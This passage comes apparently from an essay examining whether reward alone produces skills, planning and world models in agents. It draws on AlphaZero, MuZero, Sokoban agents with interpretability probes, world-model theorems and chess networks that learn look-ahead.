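Skills can also come from learning to predict behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network to predict the behaviour of agents in tasks with several subgoals, then trained a second network to steer the first by changing its internal activity. Each setting of the second network made the first carry out a meaningful stretch of behaviour, and the second network also learned when to switch settings. These settings work much like options, but they came from predicting sequences rather than from reward.

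The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose between the settings in new tasks with rare rewards. This selected and combined skills that had been learned through prediction, and it succeeded where ordinary reinforcement learning, which explores one action at a time, failed. Choosing between settings is like searching 64 combinations of skills instead of a billion billion sequences of moves.

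This result supports the critics' view that useful skills need not come from the agent's own reward. But reward may still have played a part in their origin, because the recorded agents were already pursuing goals. Behaviour made up of trips to one place after another is easier to predict if one notices the separate trips. The second network could find these divisions because they were already in the data, and random movements would not have contained them.

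Language models similarly learn from human text before they learn from reward, which makes their scores on tests of abstraction hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an agent into small game worlds without instructions, so it has to work out what matters, what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games. The best verified score rose from 0.50 per cent at release to 62.7 per cent in September 2026, when the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software for comparing models.

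Such a large rise makes it hard to argue that AI systems can't form useful abstractions in unfamiliar worlds. But Astra and its predecessors are pretrained models, and we can't tell from the scores how much they learned from text and how much from reward. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with different software, which included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the record of past events it can consult). Deciding what to keep from the past is a form of state abstraction, so engineers may have supplied some of the abstraction behind the higher score.

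## Whether reward produces planning

An agent with a good set of skills still has to choose among them. It may choose by habit, or it may plan, which means predicting where each choice would lead and picking the one with the best expected result.

"Reward Is Enough" includes planning among a squirrel's abilities, because the squirrel has to decide where to store its nuts. But storing food can look planned when it isn't. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt found that squirrels raised indoors, which had never seen soil or a winter, still made the movements of burying a nut on a bare floor. The behavior evolved because it helped earlier squirrels survive, but a squirrel can perform it without predicting anything.

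### A table of good moves

Suppose a squirrel plans the best route to its stores every day. We could make a table of what it does in every situation and build a second squirrel that chooses each action by looking it up in the table. The two squirrels have the same policy, so they earn the same return, and no reward that depends on their behaviour could favour the one that plans.

A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis may not see the difference between the two squirrels as a problem. Silver and colleagues claim that reward is enough to "drive behaviour that exhibits" the abilities of intelligence, and the second squirrel behaves as well as the first. But the difference matters when memory is limited or the world changes.

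If the squirrel has 40 stores, each full or empty, there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations, and the table needs an entry for each one at every place in the wood. A planner needs only a map, 40 facts about the stores and a way to compare routes. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, so no computer could hold a complete table for either game.

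When a storm brings down a branch, a look-up table has no entry for the altered wood, while a planner can correct its map. But an agent could also follow a simple rule, such as "go to the nearest full store", which takes little memory and works in many new situations. The essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from look-up tables to ideal agents that model their surroundings from moment to moment, with people somewhere in between. Success in new situations is therefore evidence of planning, but proving it requires knowing how the agent works inside.

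### What people gave AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the main example in "Reward is enough", certainly plans, because its designers wrote the planner. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game. One cycle of play and training goes as follows:

1. The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest score (defined below).
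2. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program adds the position to the tree and updates the average value of every move on the path.
3. After the last simulation, the program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often. It then does the same for the other side.
4. At the end of the game, the rules give a result of +1, 0 or −1.
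5. The program adjusts the network so that its values move towards the result of the game, and its move probabilities move towards the share of simulations that tried each move.

The score of a move in a simulation is

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far by trying the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 simulations, move A has P = 0.7, n = 80 and Q = 0.1, and move B has P = 0.3, n = 20 and Q = 0.3. With c = 1, A scores 0.1 + 7/81 ≈ 0.19 and B scores 0.3 + 3/21 ≈ 0.44, so the next simulation tries B. If B ends up with 600 of the 800 simulations, training moves the network's probability for B from 30 per cent towards 75 per cent. The next search of a similar position then starts with a better guess.

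| Part of AlphaZero | Source |
|---|---|
| Legal moves and the result of a finished game | Rules that people wrote |
| Tree search and the formula for choosing moves to explore | A method that people wrote |
| An opponent of equal strength | Self-play, which people set up |
| The value of a position | Learned from the results of games |
| Which moves to consider first | Learned from the search, which relied on the learned values |

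AlphaZero learned to judge positions from the final result of each game, but it didn't learn to look ahead that way. Its planner contained very little knowledge of any particular game. *Learning to Play* points out that one architecture was enough for chess, shogi and Go, and that AlphaZero slightly outperformed its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, without using the symmetries of the Go board.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go through a very similar cycle. DeepMind tested its network with and without search, and the ratings it published in 2017 show how much the search contributed.

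| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below its opponent should expect to score about one point in 200,000 games. The network alone was still nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional champion. Part of this strength also came from planning, because the network was trained to choose the moves that the search preferred.

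The judgement AlphaZero learned from reward also let its search succeed with far fewer positions per second. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and defeated Stockfish, a conventional program that examined 70 million. This is good evidence that reward can make a planner far more effective, but it can't show that reward would have produced the planner.

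### MuZero's own rules

AlphaZero's successor MuZero searches without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns an observation, such as an image of the board, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network. A learned model predicts how each action would change the hidden state and what reward would follow. Another part of the network estimates the value of each hidden state and the best moves from it. MuZero uses these predictions in a tree search much like AlphaZero's, but over hidden states instead of real positions.

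MuZero's hidden states only have to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and the moves that the search will choose, in line with the value equivalence principle. They don't have to reproduce the board. MuZero remained superhuman at chess, shogi and Go, and it outperformed earlier systems on Atari video games without being given their rules.

In a board game, MuZero learns all these predictions ultimately from the final result, either directly or through the search. MuZero is therefore evidence that reward can produce a world model good enough for planning. But people wrote the tree search, so MuZero didn't have to learn how to plan, and it got the legal moves from the real game at the start of each search.

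### Sokoban without a planner

A fairer test of the learning conjecture would leave out the planner. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues, including Silver, did this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a puzzle impossible. The levels had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid.

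The agent earned 10 for completing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 per step. Solving a four-box level in 60 steps earns 10 + 4 − 0.6 = 13.4 if no box starts on a target. The reward encourages progress but includes nothing for thinking ahead, and the nearest target may be the wrong one for a box.

The agent's network, called DRC, had three layers of memory arranged in a grid like the puzzle itself, and it updated all three layers three times before each move. This gave the agent somewhere to store intermediate results and time to improve them, but it had no search or other built-in planning procedure, and no separate world model. Guez and colleagues compared DRC with other networks, three of which had structures designed to help with planning.

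| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, without memory) | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (built to simulate possible futures) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (built like a search tree) | 1% | 57% |
| VIN (built to calculate values across a map) | 12% | 56% |

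The general networks that kept the layout of the puzzle did better than the specialised ones. The recurrent network without a grid did much worse than DRC, so recurrence alone was not enough. An inductive bias towards spatial structure and repeated calculation, rather than planning, still mattered. VIN did better at first on a simpler navigation task that suited it, solving 80 per cent of levels after a million steps while DRC solved only 30 per cent. After ten million steps DRC was slightly ahead, with 99 per cent against 97.

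The agent had never seen these levels, so it can't have been looking up memorised solutions. DRC also coped with seven boxes after training with four, losing only 3.5 per cent of its performance. I2A had lost 34 per cent in a similar test. Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour, and ask whether a definition should exclude a network that has learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. They think a planner should handle new situations, learn from limited data and improve when it has more time to think.

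In a test of whether extra time helps, the trained agent had to wait up to ten steps at the start of a level. The puzzle stayed the same, but the network kept calculating, and it then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network without the grid didn't improve. A table of moves wouldn't benefit from waiting either, because its entry for the position would be the same after ten steps.

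*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent learned to solve those without the extra time. The agent also learned to gain time by pacing around at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Five steps of pacing reduce the reward by 0.05 and solving a level adds at least 10, so pacing raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. Reward can therefore favour thinking when thinking leads to better actions, even though it can't distinguish an agent that thinks from a perfect lookup table.

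People can still write a better planner for the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80 per cent of them in less than 48 minutes, while a conventional tree search guided by a small network solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

### Changing the agent's plan

Better play after a pause is only behavioural evidence of planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network trained for 250 million steps on a slightly smaller version of Sokoban. They counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and let them influence its actions.

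The researchers guessed that the network would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". To test this, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict these answers from the network's memory at that square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could compute little itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the puzzle, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the agent's future route.

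The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the network's memory of squares on the short route, and a pattern pointing towards the long route at its start. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

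| Layer of the network changed | Agent takes the long route (random patterns) | Agent pushes the box along the long route (random patterns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The patterns therefore influence what the agent does. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its future moves improved with each round of calculation, as they would if the network were refining a plan. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once these patterns had become clear.

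The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic. In some examples, the network first planned an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It seemed to build plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to extend several in parallel. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces this process to particular channels of the network's memory, where small filters extend a path from one square to the next. In a simple form of evaluation, obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it.

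These experiments are the best evidence that reward can produce planning. Nobody gave the agent a planner, examples of plans or a reward for planning. But Sokoban is small and involves no chance, the agent sees the whole puzzle, and the network's memory is laid out in a grid that matches the puzzle's. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

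### Must a capable agent know its world?

A mathematical result seems to apply more widely than experiments with one puzzle. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

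The argument assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and makes no random choices. Its goal can be any sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

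The proof works by inferring the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a squirrel has a 0.7 probability of landing a jump. An experimenter gives it the goal of attempting the jump ten times and lets it choose between two ways to succeed. If it first flicks its tail left, it must land at most r of the jumps, and if it flicks its tail right, it must land more than r.

| r | Chance of landing at most r times | Chance of landing more than r times | Best first action |
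|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best squirrel switches from right to left at r = 7. If it landed only half its jumps, it would switch at 5. The experimenter can therefore use the squirrel's choices to estimate the probability that it lands a jump, and can repeat the process for every other state and action. A less capable squirrel's choices are less informative because, with δ = 0.4, it could also switch at 8.

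If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer sequences of subgoals must therefore have more accurate models, even if they often fail. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

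Short-sighted agents are an exception. A squirrel that only ever has to reach a state with its next action needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. It would choose jumping over climbing whether jumping worked 70 per cent of the time and climbing 40 per cent, or jumping 90 per cent and climbing 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent can't be used to infer useful bounds on any of the probabilities.

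The theorem doesn't prove that capable agents plan. A vast table of correct answers to all the experimenter's questions would satisfy it, because one could work out the probabilities from the answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, could suggest a stronger result. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also warns that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing such a model.

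*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions and extends the theorem to agents that make random choices, provided δ is below one half. If δ were one half or more, the squirrel could toss a coin between left and right every time. This would always give it at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

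Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. The squirrel might choose between landing several jumps in a row and missing a single jump. If its probability of landing each jump is 0.7, three landings in a row have a chance of 0.34, one miss has a chance of 0.30 and four landings in a row have a chance of 0.24. A squirrel that always chooses the likelier option therefore prefers three landings to a miss, and a miss to four landings. An observer can infer from these two choices alone that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

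His extension to agents that can't see the whole state is odder, because it holds even when every state looks the same. The goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. Moving mostly at random is then a good strategy, because the agent has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes, or if delay is penalized. Both conditions are normal in reinforcement learning, where the agent observes its rewards and discounting reduces the value of later ones.

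*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) instead recovers the rules of the environment from the Q-values of agents that can pursue many goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the related question of what a competent agent must keep in memory.

### Does one reward ask enough questions?

These theorems concern agents that can pursue many goals, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns agents with one reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much the optimal policy for one reward reveals about the world. If every policy is equally likely in advance to be optimal, it reveals n log₂ m bits about a world with n states and m actions. For 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of that world has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the optimal policy for one reward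 leaves most of the model undetermined.

The form of the reward matters as well. According to *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026), knowing the best actions for every possible reward usually determines the probabilities uniquely if rewards may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not if they depend only on the current state and action.

A defender of "Reward is enough" can reply that an agent with a single reward faces many different choices in a rich world. Suppose the squirrel can walk to a nut of size 1 or jump towards a nut of size x, with a 0.7 chance of landing and no other downside. The expected reward for jumping is 0.7x, so the squirrel should jump whenever x is more than about 1.43. If it meets nuts of many sizes, it has to switch from walking to jumping at about that size, and an observer could work out the probability of landing from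 its choices. If the distant nut always has a size of 2, the squirrel should jump for any probability above one half, so its choices reveal much less about the probability.

A varied world can therefore partly substitute for varied goals, and Richens and colleagues need only a small set of simple goals for their proof. But their theorem requires an agent that can pursue goals about every part of its world, even where a falling leaf will land, whereas the squirrel's reward gives it reason to model only what affects its food.

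### Look-ahead learned by prediction

Networks can also learn to look ahead without maximising a reward directly. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, trains its network to predict the results of games and the moves a tree search ranks highest. The program normally plays using a search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the network alone.

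The researchers chose tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Altering the network's activity on the squares where later moves would land changed its choice of first move far more than altering its activity on most other squares. A simple probe of the network's activity could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. The study didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead behaviour varies greatly between positions.

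A network that looks ahead doesn't always act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied puzzles that Leela's network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final answer. The look-ahead seems to work in these cases, but learned preferences for other kinds of move override it. By Bush and colleagues' standard, such a network has formed a plan without following it.

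Leela isn't entirely independent of reward, because the search it imitates relies on values learned from wins and losses. Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind provided a cleaner example in 2024, when they trained a network to predict Stockfish's judgements of positions from ten million games. Without any search, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Its strong play doesn't show that it looks ahead internally.

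A network can also learn about its world from prediction when nobody in the data is trying to win. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using randomly generated games. Without any reward, the network developed an internal representation of the board, and changing that representation changed the moves it predicted. As Richens and colleagues point out, though, a representation of the current state is less than a model that can predict what happens next.

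Chess networks trained by imitation learn from a planner, just as language models learn from text by people who had already thought their problems through. Learning to predict a planner's output can transfer the results of planning, and may transfer some of the method too. The Sokoban agents had no planner to learn from, so their plans are stronger evidence for the learning conjecture than anything in AlphaZero or Leela.
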